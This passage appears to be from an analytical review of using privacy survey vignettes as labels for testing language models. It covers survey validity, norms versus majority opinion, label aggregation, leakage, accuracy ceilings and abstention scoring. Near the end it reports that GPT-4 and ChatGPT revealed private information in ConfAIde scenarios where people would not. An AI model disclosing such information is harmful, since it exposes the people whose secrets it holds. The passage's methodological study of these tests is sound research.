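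Some evidence suggests that people did not read closely. In a pilot with 25 people, Tran and colleagues required respondents to spend at least five seconds on each vignette. To their surprise, the survey took notably longer and respondents liked it less, so they removed the requirement. A typical vignette has about 55 words and takes roughly 14 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A five-second minimum should not delay anyone who reads all of it, so many of the pilot respondents would probably have moved on sooner without it. They may have learned to look only for the words that change, which is a reasonable way to read the same template 30 times but makes a changed word easy to miss.

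The final survey had a weak safeguard against skimming. Tran and colleagues discarded responses completed in under nine minutes, but reading 30 vignettes in full takes about seven, which would leave two minutes for 60 ratings and several dozen other questions. Someone who finished in just over nine minutes had almost certainly skimmed, although the median time of 17 and a half minutes is long enough to read the vignettes properly.

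Skimming alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the smart-home survey, ratings for different recipients differed by the equivalent of 20 points on a 100-point scale, even when the owner had consented. For skimming to reduce that difference to about 3.5 points, the most that is consistent with the chatbot estimates, respondents would have to ignore the recipient completely in more than 80 per cent of ratings. The 20-point figure may be too high, however, because respondents compared all eight recipients on the first page before rating each one in its own grid.

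Small distortions can still add up. If half of the ratings ignored the recipient and the hospital's advantage applied to only one purpose in eight, a 35-point advantage would shrink to an average of about 2.2 points.

The vignettes' wording, "your ChatGPT conversations were shared," also leaves out who shared them. A respondent who imagines the chatbot company selling the conversations may object equally to every buyer. If so, people's indifference to the recipient would apply to sales by the company and might disappear if the user had sent the conversations to the hospital herself.

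The purpose had no clear effect, which counts against another possible explanation, that stating it worked as intended. On this explanation, people trust hospitals only because they assume that hospitals provide care, and the trust disappears once the vignette gives a different purpose. When Frik and colleagues varied recipient and purpose separately for smart-home data, both had an effect.

Researchers could use the public data to test the hospital explanation directly, since about 160 ratings concern a hospital assessing mental health. Judging from the published standard errors, they could estimate any special advantage of that combination with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 17-point advantage that the averages might conceal would be easy to detect. Comparing the first ten vignettes with the last ten would show whether the recipient mattered before respondents got tired. Tran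 and colleagues also logged response times, which could show whether slower readers distinguished more between recipients.

Only a new survey can test the effect of sentence order. The most useful version would shuffle the sentences, name the sender, and pair each recipient with purposes that suit it, along with a few that don't. If a hospital and an advertiser still received the same ratings, that would be much stronger evidence that people disregard the recipient. For now, a tester who labels chatbot flows as if the recipient makes no difference may be ignoring an effect that the existing survey was unable to detect.

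## Whether ratings predict conduct or settle what is appropriate

A tester who uses vignette ratings as labels may be assuming that people would act on their ratings, or that an information flow is appropriate if most people accept it. Either assumption can be false even if the survey is well designed, because people may not act on the views they report, and a majority can be wrong about what is appropriate.

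### Survey answers compared with real decisions

To check survey answers against conduct, researchers need real decisions about cases whose details they know. Swiss naturalisation votes come unusually close to meeting this need. Until 2003, some municipalities let residents vote by secret ballot on each immigrant's citizenship application. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described the applicant, with details such as age, education, origin and language skills.

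In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. Each person completed ten tasks involving invented applicants with the same kinds of details. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, which showed applicants singly or in pairs and described them in a paragraph or a table. They then compared 21 effects, such as the effect of being Turkish instead of Dutch, with the effects in the real votes. They also repeated one layout with students and staff of a Zurich university.

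| Layout | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Pairs in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Pairs in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| Single applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Single applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Pairs in a table, must choose one (students and staff) | 7 | 28 | not possible |

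Origin mattered most in the real votes. Rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar Dutch applicants. Respondents who saw pairs of applicants in a table showed almost exactly the same bias, but those who read a paragraph about a single applicant showed no significant effect of origin. An average gap of 4 points is therefore worse than it seems, because most details barely affected the votes and a survey that found no effects at all would also have been off by only about 3 or 4 points on average.

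This counts against privacy surveys that show one paragraph at a time, as the chatbot survey did. It also complicates the advice to choose the layout that most resembles the decision under test, because the single paragraph looked most like the voters' leaflet but predicted the votes poorly. Hainmueller and colleagues think that pairs kept respondents more engaged, since fewer respondents who saw pairs accepted everyone. If so, the grids in the home surveys may have improved attention while also creating contrast effects.

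Even the best layout predicted that voters would reject 21 per cent of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37 per cent. That error matters little for estimating the effect of a detail, but a great deal for labels, which depend on the overall level. If privacy ratings were too lenient by the same 16 points, a flow that 45 per cent of people would accept in practice would seem to have 61 per cent support.

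In a German hiring study, the overall invitation rate in a survey was close to the real one, but the effects of applicants' characteristics did not match. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers who had advertised apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge eight similar profiles in a survey, and 480 did so. The invitation rate was 54 per cent in reality and 59 per cent in the survey, although the mix of profiles differed. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 points in reality and by almost nothing in the survey. Dropping out of university made no significant difference in reality but lowered it by 5 points in the survey. The results came no closer when the researchers looked only at respondents who took their time or were less inclined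 to give socially desirable answers.

Forster and Neugebauer conclude that vignettes are unsuitable for studying hiring behaviour, but they still recommend them for studying normative judgements, their original purpose. Ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal and socially condemned. Employers did not discriminate against applicants with Turkish names in their survey answers, but they did in their hiring decisions. Some may have written only what they thought they were supposed to say, but that required knowing the norm. The survey would therefore be the better source for labels of appropriate conduct.

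### The privacy paradox

Privacy researchers call the mismatch between people's stated concerns and what they actually disclose the privacy paradox. In 2016, Martin and Nissenbaum set out to answer the argument against regulation based on this mismatch.

Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions*, observed such a mismatch in a photo-sharing game. Their 40 participants took photos of themselves imitating 16 emojis and rated how likely they would be to share each photo online. The researchers then placed each photo in a grid with pictures of three other people, like a screenshot of a video call. Participants bid game credits to have the group picture shared or withheld, saw what the other players wanted, and could change their minds in a second round.

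| Stated likelihood of sharing | Cases | Chose "share" in both rounds | Chose "not share" in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 223 | 26% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 148 | 35% | 59% |
| Unsure | 134 | 46% | 40% |
| Likely | 117 | 54% | 35% |
| Very likely | 18 | 56% | 28% |

Participants chose to share about a quarter of the photos they had said they were very unlikely to share. Aydin and colleagues attribute this to the privacy paradox, in which people state more concern about privacy than they act on. But participants also withheld 35 per cent of the photos they had said they were likely to share, which overstated concern cannot explain. The ratings were still informative, since participants chose to share more often as their stated likelihood rose.

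The two measures also concerned different photos. Participants rated a portrait of themselves but voted in the game on a group picture, where a grimace may be less embarrassing. They earned lottery tickets for being on the winning side in both rounds, which gave them a reason to vote with the majority they expected. The researchers kept the photos on their own server and later deleted them, so choosing "share" exposed nobody. The study therefore compares people's predictions with their choices in a game, so it is weak evidence about what they disclose in real life.

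### Why people allow what they call unacceptable

A real gap between ratings and conduct would not prove the ratings wrong. Someone might rate the permanent storage of her voice recordings as completely unacceptable but own a speaker that stores them permanently. She may not know about the storage, because the manufacturer switched it on by default and made the setting hard to find, or she may be unable to refuse it without giving up the speaker. Her conduct shows what she puts up with under those conditions, but her rating is about the storage itself.

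*Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (Rader, 2023) gives some evidence on the role of ignorance. Rader surveyed 746 Americans without technical training, each about one of three uses of a phone. Of those asked about location tracking, 62 per cent said they allowed it. They then read that tracking could reveal how often a person goes to the toilet, and rated how likely they would be to allow it if that were possible. The average was 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.4 among those asked about using the phone as an alarm clock, which could reveal only how often a person overslept.

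Some people who allow tracking had probably never considered what it could reveal. The evidence is only suggestive, because a yes-or-no answer about current habits is hard to compare with a score out of ten, and nobody checked whether respondents changed their settings. Rader adds that people often have few alternatives, especially at work or in education, and that companies ask for consent before people have a good idea of what they are agreeing to.

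Researchers could attribute any gap between ratings and conduct to ignorance and default settings, so that explanation needs a test. Suppose 70 per cent of smart-speaker owners rate storing recordings unacceptable, but only 10 per cent switch it off. Researchers could have the speaker explain the storage during set-up and require each owner to accept or refuse it, with no default. If 65 per cent then refused, ignorance and the default would account for most of the gap. If only 15 per cent refused, the ratings would be a poor guide to what owners want from their own speakers. The ratings could still reflect a norm, because people sometimes break rules they believe in.

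### Personal acceptance and shared norms

A high rating shows that one respondent accepts what the vignette describes. If enough respondents agree, a researcher can conclude that most people accept it. Neither finding shows that it is right. What most people accept is also different from what they think most people accept. Rader draws on Cristina Bicchieri, who studies social norms and holds that people follow them because of what they believe others do or approve of.

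These beliefs can be mistaken. In pluralistic ignorance, people go along with a practice they privately dislike because they wrongly assume that everyone else approves. For example, someone may see voice assistants in all her neighbours' homes and conclude that nobody else minds being recorded.

Rader asked respondents whether a use of the phone was OK, and what percentage of people in their area would say so.

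| Use of the phone | Respondents who said it was OK | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | 98% | 69% |
| Digital cookbook | 96% | 62% |
| Location tracking | 72% | 50% |

She then described "somebody like you" living in a place where either most or few residents used their phones this way, and either most or few approved of it. In the alarm version, respondents rated this person about 1.4 points likelier, on the 0-to-10 scale, to use the phone as an alarm when most residents did so and approved than when few did either. Their ratings of their own future use did not rise in the same way. Respondents also reported high concern about privacy (4.3 out of 5), and Rader concludes that pluralistic ignorance is probably at work.

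The table doesn't fit that conclusion well. Under pluralistic ignorance, people should overestimate how many others approve, but these respondents underestimated it. When 98 per cent approve, almost any wrong guess is too low, but that doesn't explain the 22-point gap for location tracking. Rader could still be right about the inferences drawn from the data. The approval question mentioned location tracking but not toilet visits, so the survey doesn't show how many people approve of inferring toilet visits or think their neighbours do.

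With 72 per cent approval, location tracking would be labelled acceptable even under a two-thirds rule. Yet respondents guessed, on average, that only half of the people around them would agree. If a privacy norm is a shared expectation, the norm supporting this practice is weak despite the majority approval. Researchers could detect such cases by also asking vignette respondents what share of people would find the flow acceptable.

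Tests of language models can blur the same distinction. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's study of privacy bias reproduces a prompt from the test by Mireshghallah and colleagues. The prompt asks how much "people" would agree that a scenario meets "my" privacy expectations, which a model could reasonably read as a question about the public or about one person.

### Judging the norm itself

Nissenbaum does not think an established norm settles what is appropriate. In a passage of her 2009 book *Privacy in Context* that the research-network consortium Internet2 reproduces, she writes that people's expectations rest not only on habit and convention but also on confidence that information flows support the moral and political principles of social life. Elsewhere, she warns that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others".

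In the Swiss votes, majorities penalised applicants for their origin, although the Swiss constitution prohibits such discrimination. The survey layout that best predicted the votes also reproduced this penalty most closely. Its answers would therefore be good labels for predicting votes but bad labels for judging how people should have voted.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum presents contextual integrity as giving grounds for accepting or rejecting disruptive practices. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) describe three levels of this assessment. Suppose a voice assistant sends its owner's sleeping hours to her health insurer in return for a discount, and 65 per cent of respondents accept this.

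- **Interests:** who gains and who loses? Sound sleepers get the discount, while night-shift workers and parents of babies pay more.
- **Moral and political principles:** is it fair to charge people more because they work at night, and is consent free if refusing it costs money?
- **The purposes and values of the context:** does the flow help people to get health care? If customers hide their insomnia from a doctor to protect a discount, it works against that purpose.

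The 65 per cent figure is relevant to the question of interests but cannot settle the other two questions. The assessment can also support a flow that people dislike. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mention that American doctors must report certain diseases. Patients may consider this a breach of confidence, but it serves public health.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu used these ideas to review nine studies that apply contextual integrity to language models. Seven specified all five parameters of an information flow. Only one treated privacy as a matter of appropriate flow, while the others recast it as preventing leaks, sharing as little as possible or complying with the law. All nine relied on stand-ins for privacy norms, such as statutes or crowd ratings, and none assessed whether the norms were legitimate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu still see some value in the studies. They regard surveys as a starting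 point and want researchers to claim less for them.

That criticism of the claims is fair, because a model that agrees with a survey majority has matched people's stated preferences, and the theory requires more than that to show that the model respects privacy. The criticism is less helpful to someone who has to choose a label, since hardly any available source would qualify as a norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among experts such as academics, government representatives and industry professionals, but they do not mention the people whose data is at stake.

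### The case for deferring to the people affected

Somebody has to decide whether a flow of information serves the purposes of health care, and experts disagree and have interests of their own. The people affected live with the result, and they know things about their own lives that outsiders miss. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) invokes a "social license", meaning that using people's data for a public benefit is legitimate only if the population permits it. On this view, a survey of what people accept is part of the case for legitimacy, not just a substitute for ethical analysis.

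This argument is strongest when everyone shares the benefits and burdens equally. It is weaker in the insurance example, because the customers who gain from the discount cannot consent for those who pay for it. A respondent who spends a few seconds on a vignette may not have thought of the night-shift workers.

Susser and Bonotti propose studying privacy norms with mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate before they give an opinion. This would help with hasty answers, but it raises the question of whether such a group should decide for everyone else. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting such groups make political decisions would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the whole system. If a group that has deliberated should not decide for everyone else, online workers rating vignettes have an even weaker claim to do so. Her objection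 concerns binding decisions, however, so ratings could still serve as evidence of which information flows people would want justified.

### Whose norm a survey measures

Deferring to the public also requires deciding which public to ask. In December 2022, Gerdon had 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom rate hypothetical uses of data for research or public planning. Each person rated four vignettes, one for each type of data, on a seven-point scale. British respondents were the most accepting overall and Germans the least. This ranking doesn't fit a common theory that people in individualist countries want more control over their data, because the United Kingdom is the most individualist of the three on the index Gerdon used.

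Respondents in the three countries also ranked recipients differently. For social media data, Spanish respondents preferred researchers at an internet company to university researchers, British respondents preferred the university, and Germans hardly distinguished between them, so a researcher who pooled the three countries might conclude that the recipient made no difference. For the other types of data, Spanish respondents slightly preferred university researchers. Warin and colleagues, by contrast, found the same ranking of listeners in Germany and Singapore.

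Gerdon warns that most of the effects for social media data could be due to chance. The difference in overall acceptance is larger, but people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently, and "appropriate" may not translate exactly. The respondents came from an opt-in commercial panel with quotas only for age and gender. Such a panel is better for comparing versions of a vignette than for estimating how many Germans accept one.

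Five months later, 1,110 of the same people rated the same vignettes again, and average acceptance had changed little. Norms can change faster in a crisis. An earlier study by Gerdon and colleagues found that acceptance of using smartphone health data to contain disease rose between 2019 and spring 2020, as the pandemic began. Labels collected before such an event may be out of date soon after it.

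Samples from the same country can also disagree. The Zurich students and staff in the Swiss study did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, but they rejected Germans 10 points more often than Dutch applicants. A researcher with only that sample would have badly misjudged how Swiss voters treated immigrants. Most of the home and chatbot surveys recruited Americans online. The majority views in those surveys may be a reasonable guide for an assistant sold to similar people, but a tester who applies them to users in Spain or to domestic workers is assuming that these groups agree with the respondents, which the surveys did not measure.

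## Converting survey answers into labels for a test

Suppose 100 people rate an invented flow in which a voice assistant sends its owner's sleeping hours to a fitness app. One of them, Eva, gives it a 4.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 20 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 10 |

A tester who wants to score a language model on this flow could turn the ratings into a label in several reasonable ways, but they lead to different labels:

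| Rule | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Eva's own answer | 4 | appropriate |
| Majority, neutral answers dropped | 40 of 75 accept | appropriate |
| Majority, neutral answers kept | 40 of 100 accept | inappropriate |
| Average rating, cut-off at 3 | 2.95 | inappropriate |
| Two-thirds majority | neither side reaches it | none |

A model that classifies the flow as appropriate is scored as correct under the first two rules and incorrect under the next two, even though the survey answers are the same.

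### One person's answer or the majority's

The first choice is whose opinion the label should represent. Suppose two models judge three flows, which 90, 60 and 20 per cent of people accept. Model A accepts the first two, while Model B accepts only the first.

| What counts as correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer | 100% | 67% |
| Each person's own answer | 77% | 70% |

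The models differ only on the second flow, where opinion is divided. With majority labels, Model B gets that flow wrong. With individual answers, Model B disagrees with 60 per cent of people and Model A with 40 per cent, so the gap between their scores shrinks from 33 points to 7.

Majority labels suit a test of default settings, which have to be the same for everyone. If the model is meant to act for one person, that person's own answers are better labels. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, treats these as separate tests, adds a third that scores a model against the whole distribution of answers, and warns against mixing them. For example, a score of 77 per cent on one of the other tests should not be compared with the 100 per cent possible on majority labels.

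A majority label also depends on who happened to answer. If 60 per cent of the public accept a flow, a random group of five will have a majority against it 32 per cent of the time. Such mismatches are much rarer with more raters. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes between a model's agreement with the raters' combined label and its accuracy against a true label that nobody has observed. A model that always predicted the public's majority view would score only 68 per cent on such flows if each label came from five people.

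Adding more raters does not help a group that is always in the minority. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people with experience relevant to a question may be rare among online workers, in which case a majority vote overrules them. Domestic workers could easily be outvoted when rating a camera in their employer's kitchen.

### Neutral answers and cut-offs

Neutral answers can change a score even when the model gives the same answer every time. Suppose 30 people accept a flow, 20 are neutral and 50 reject it, and a model always answers "inappropriate":

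| Treatment of neutral answers | Score |
|---|---|
| A third category that the model never chooses | 50% |
| Dropped | 62.5% |
| Counted as not accepting | 70% |

Dropping them makes the test easier, because it removes the cases where people are least sure. It can also change whose answers the test uses. For the education survey, Flemings and colleagues removed the "doesn't make sense" answers, and then everyone who had fewer than 70 answers left. Each person had answered 88 or 89 questions, so this excluded anyone who had chosen "doesn't make sense" about 19 or more times. This left 302 of the 451 respondents.

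A model will rarely predict the exact rating on a 100-point slider, so the tester has to decide how large an error to accept. Flemings and Annavaram count a prediction as correct if it differs from the rating by no more than 15 per cent of the scale's range. Under this rule, a prediction on a five-point scale must match the rating exactly. On the slider, a prediction of 55 counts as correct for a rating of 45, even though the two are on opposite sides of neutral.

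They also tested other tolerances. When they widened the margin from 20 to 25 per cent, their best model's average score rose from 42 to 63 per cent, because answers one step away on a five-point scale now counted as correct. Giving the model information about the respondent's experience and attitudes improved its score by about 4 points at the narrower margin but only 0.3 points at the wider one.

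### Leakage between examples and test items

To test whether a model can learn one person's preferences, researchers show it some of that person's answers and hold back others. Flemings and colleagues split each person's answers at random. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, using 80 per cent of the answers to write a short description of the person and the rest to test it. No question appeared on both sides of the split, but the examples could still reveal the test answers, a problem called leakage.

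In one grid of the voice-assistant survey, respondents answered questions about sharing frequently played music with each of ten kinds of people. If the model is given Eva's refusals for her siblings, housemates and neighbours, it can guess her answer for visitors with little understanding of privacy.

A held-back row usually has neighbours from the same grid among the examples. Fawaz and colleagues count about 144 data-sharing questions per respondent. If a tester draws 60 of those answers as examples, each row has about a 42 per cent chance of being included. A held-back row from a ten-row grid has nine neighbours, so on average nearly four of them will be examples, and the chance that none will be is below 1 per cent. Neutral answers reduce these figures a little. If 80 per cent of the answers are used as examples, the average is about seven. Fawaz and colleagues attribute the high scores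 on this survey to its repetitive structure. Rows of the same grid differ in exactly one detail, which makes them the kind of precedent that ARIEL searches for.

The example answers also leak a person's response style. Suppose half of the respondents reject 90 per cent of flows and the other half accept 90 per cent. A constant answer scores 50 per cent overall, but a model that reads the examples and repeats each person's usual answer scores 90 per cent without considering the flow. A useful agent may well exploit this, since a person who refuses nearly everything probably wants an agent that does the same. But the score is weak evidence that the model can tell one flow from another, so the tester should also report the score from repeating each person's usual answer. A random split also leaves artefacts of the layout on both sides, so a model can gain credit for predicting them.

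A stricter test holds back whole grids, so the model must predict Eva's answers about music without having seen any of them. Holding back every question about a type of data, or about a recipient, is stricter still. To test knowledge of shared norms, the tester can instead hold back all of some respondents' answers and compare the model's answers with them.

### What a constant answer scores

The voice-assistant test set that Flemings and colleagues built has 5,000 labels, of which 3,235, or 64.7 per cent, are "inappropriate". A program that always gives that answer therefore has an accuracy of 64.7 per cent. Flemings and colleagues report F1 scores instead, which combine two other measures. For the "inappropriate" class, they are:

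precision = correct "inappropriate" answers ÷ all "inappropriate" answers given

recall = correct "inappropriate" answers ÷ all flows labelled "inappropriate"

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The constant program has a precision of 0.647 and a recall of 1, because it never misses an inappropriate flow. Its F1 is 2 × 0.647 ÷ 1.647, or 78.6 per cent. The table compares it with some other simple cases on the same labels (figures in per cent):

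| Answers | Accuracy | F1, "inappropriate" | F1, "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "inappropriate" | 64.7 | 78.6 | 0 |
| Always "appropriate" | 35.3 | 0 | 52.2 |
| A coin toss | 50.0 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| Right 80% of the time in each class | 80.0 | 83.8 | 73.8 |

A program can get an F1 of 78.6 per cent here by giving the same answer to every question. Flemings and colleagues report F1 for both classes, which reveals such a program because its F1 is zero for the class it never predicts, as the last column shows.

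The F1 scores in the last row could also mislead a reader into thinking that the model is too cautious about sharing. The model recognises both kinds of flow equally well, but its F1 is 10 points lower for "appropriate" because appropriate flows are rarer. The same error rate on the other flows therefore produces more false positives relative to the number of appropriate flows. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall in the two classes, avoids this problem. It is 80 per cent for the last row and 50 per cent for the other three.

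Base rates also differ between surveys. In the education test set, 54.4 per cent of the labels are "inappropriate". A model with 70 per cent accuracy is therefore 16 points better than always giving the most common label in that set, but only 5 points better on the voice-assistant labels.

### Why a perfect judge scores less than 100 per cent

Respondents make errors, and no model can predict random ones. If people repeat their own yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the earlier formula for agreement can be turned round to give q, the probability that a single answer is wrong:

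q = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2 = (1 − √0.6) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.11

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) derive the same relationship in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define the correct answer as the one a person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers. A judge who always gave that answer would match about 89 per cent of the recorded answers, which is the accuracy ceiling.

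The ceiling is higher than the 80 per cent repeat rate because both of a respondent's answers can contain errors, whereas a perfect judge makes none. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show this with simulated raters who apply the same rule with random error. Two raters had an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, while a simple model trained on their answers had 0.67 against them. Because the raters were identical, the result also applies to one person answering twice. A model that matches a respondent 83 per cent of the time is therefore not necessarily "better than human", even if she matches herself only 80 per cent of the time.

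The figure of 89 per cent assumes that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that people are perfectly consistent about 60 per cent of flows and answer the rest by coin toss. They will still repeat themselves 80 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but the ceiling falls to 80 per cent because nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. If errors are independent, a repeat rate of 80 per cent is compatible with any ceiling from 80 to 89 per cent. Gordon and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by grouping items by how contested they are and estimating an error rate for each group.

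Disagreement between people sets a lower ceiling on the accuracy of any model that gives everyone the same answer. If 70 per cent of respondents accept a flow, a model that predicts the norm perfectly will answer "appropriate" and match only 70 per cent of individuals. That figure already includes respondents' random errors, so subtracting them again would count them twice. With q at 0.11, the correction that Clayton and colleagues use puts the true share who accept the flow at about 76 per cent. The model would then match the true views of about 76 per cent of people but the recorded answers of only 70 per cent.

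For a set of flows, this ceiling is the average size of the majority. For the three flows that 90, 60 and 20 per cent of people accept, it is (90 + 60 + 80) ÷ 3, or 77 per cent, so Model A had the highest possible score.

Gordon and colleagues show how much this matters for judging whether online comments are toxic. Models scored up to 0.95 on majority labels, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that always gave the majority's answer would score 1 on those labels, but it scored only 0.73 against the researchers' estimates of individual raters' settled views.

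Small groups of raters make the ceiling look higher than it is. If the public is evenly divided about a flow, five random raters will still produce a majority of three, four or five, which averages 69 per cent of the group, although the true ceiling is 50 per cent. The same inflation occurs when a tester predicts each person's answer from a majority that includes that person's own vote. With five raters and an evenly divided public, the prediction matches 69 per cent of the time even though it contains no information. Flemings and Annavaram acknowledge that their majority comparison includes the tested respondents' own answers. Including them makes little difference when hundreds of people have answered the same question.

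Inoshita avoids the circularity by estimating the ceiling from half of the raters and scoring the model on the other half. The ceiling is still uncertain when there are few raters. For a set of online comments, each labelled for emotion by about three people, estimates of the unavoidable error rate ranged from 26 to 39 per cent depending on the statistical method. Inoshita concludes that at least a third of one classifier's errors were unavoidable, but that no single estimate can show whether the classifier had reached the ceiling.

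### Distributions as labels

A tester can avoid choosing a winner by using the shares of answers as the label, often called a soft label. For Eva's flow, the label would be 35 per cent reject, 25 per cent neutral and 40 per cent accept. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, scored systems against labels of this kind. Fawaz and colleagues measure the gap between predicted and real shares with the total variation distance:

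distance = sum of the absolute differences between the shares ÷ 2

If a model predicts 30, 20 and 50 per cent, the distance is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10, so the model puts a tenth of respondents in the wrong category.

A system can predict how many people gave each answer and still be wrong about individuals. In one test question, 54 people had judged whether an entertainment program could have their thermostat history. Fawaz and colleagues' system predicted that 47 would refuse and 7 would accept. Those totals were exactly right, but it was wrong about 4 of the people. It must have wrongly predicted 2 acceptances and 2 refusals, so it identified only 5 of the 7 people who accepted.

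Soft labels also limit the achievable accuracy when there are few raters. If 60 per cent of the public accept a flow, the share among 37 respondents will typically differ from that figure by about 6 percentage points, and the share among five by about 17. Even a perfect forecast of public opinion would appear wrong by that much.

Training models with soft labels has had encouraging but mixed results. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' distribution than majority labels did. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which studied sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels changed which comments a model got right more than how closely it matched the raters overall. Asking language models to predict the vote count did not reliably help either.

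Gordon and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a deployed system usually has to make one decision. Even if an agent correctly predicts that 60 per cent of people would share their sleeping hours with a fitness app, it must still either send a user's hours or withhold them. A distribution is therefore a good label for a model that forecasts public opinion, but a test of an agent must also score the decision that follows from the forecast.

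### Repeating questions and keeping only clear cases

Collecting better labels also raises the ceiling. If the tester asks every question twice and keeps only matching answers, a label is wrong only when the respondent made the same error both times. With q at 0.11, this removes a fifth of the items and raises the ceiling from 89 to about 98 per cent. If all the inconsistency comes from flows that people answer by coin toss, the ceiling rises less, from 80 to 87.5 per cent, because half of those answers match by chance and stay in the test.

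Few testers have the data to check how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that researchers in language processing very rarely report how often raters agree with themselves. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses data from a study whose participants repeated 17 tasks in a later wave. This lets researchers compare a simulated person's accuracy with how well the real person reproduces their own answers.

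Without repeats, testers sometimes keep only the items on which raters agree. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taking disagreements into consideration*, measured the effect of this filter on privacy-policy sentences that three people had each labelled by topic. Scores rose in nearly every category as they required more agreement, with F1 for "other" rising from 0.82 to 0.91. The filter also left very little to test in some categories. For example, all three people applied the "do not track" label to only 6 of the 13,209 sentences.

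Removing contested flows from a test can raise a model's score without improving the model. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of 60 clear flows and 60 per cent of 40 contested ones. It scores 81 per cent on the full set and 95 per cent after the filter, but users will still ask it about contested flows. The filter can also change the base rate. In the voice-assistant survey, most of the flows with the strongest agreement were ones that people rejected. If 54 of the 60 clear flows are inappropriate, always answering "inappropriate" scores 90 per cent on them, only 5 points below the model.

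Gordon and colleagues object to such filtering because it hides opinions that users still hold. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) also criticises attempts to "fix" data sets by minimising disagreement, which can come from the raters, the material or the context. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) questions the assumption that a single ground truth exists. Contested flows in privacy surveys are often those where a norm is weak or still forming, so removing them discards the cases a tester would most want to know about. As a compromise for their data, Wang and colleagues suggest scoring the model against both strict and lenient labels and reporting the gap. A privacy test could similarly give separate scores for clear and contested flows.

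### Credit for asking the user

An agent that is unsure can ask its user, so a test can allow it to abstain. Flemings and colleagues score ARIEL only on the requests it decides, excluding those it hands back to the user, and report how many it decided. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL decided 3,797 of 5,000 requests, a coverage of 76 per cent.

Abstaining on hard requests raises a system's score without improving its judgement. Suppose a system is right about 95 per cent of 80 easy requests and 55 per cent of 20 hard ones. It scores 87 per cent if it answers all of them and 95 per cent if it abstains on the hard ones. A fair comparison scores both systems on the same requests. Flemings and colleagues did this for an ordinary prompt that used the same past answers as ARIEL. On the requests that ARIEL had decided, the prompt's F1 for "appropriate" was 87.0 per cent and ARIEL's was 87.2. Most of ARIEL's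 advantage with that language model therefore came from choosing which requests to decide.

The value of knowing when to ask depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a wrong decision. In the example, answering everything produces 13 errors, while abstaining produces 4 errors and 20 questions to the user. If the penalty is 5 points for an error and 1 for a question, abstaining is better, with a total penalty of 40 against 65. If the penalty for a question rises to 3, answering everything is better, at 65 against 80.

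These drawbacks vary from person to person. In the permission survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents wanted the agent to ask again in more than half of the cases. For those respondents, asking was the correct answer, but a test with only "appropriate" and "inappropriate" labels cannot reward it.

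## How language models score against survey labels

### ConfAIde and the average rating

ConfAIde, the 2023 test that reused Martin and Nissenbaum's vignettes, has four tiers. In the first, a language model rates how sensitive each of ten types of information is. The second contains the 98 vignettes, which add a recipient and a use. The third and fourth don't use the survey format. In the third, the model has to handle someone's secret in a story with several characters, and in the fourth, it has to summarise a meeting in which not everyone should learn everything.

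Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.8 with people's average ratings in the first tier, but at only 0.1 in the third. The first figure is based on ten items, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. The second may overstate the disagreement between GPT-4 and people. If people object to nearly every disclosure in the third tier, their average ratings barely vary, and a model that gives similar ratings can still have a correlation close to zero.

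The models' disclosures are better evidence. According to the *ConfAIde* project page, GPT-4 revealed private information 39 per cent of the time in contexts where people would not, and ChatGPT did so 57 per cent of the time. These figures suggest poor models rather than noisy labels, but they describe models from 2023.

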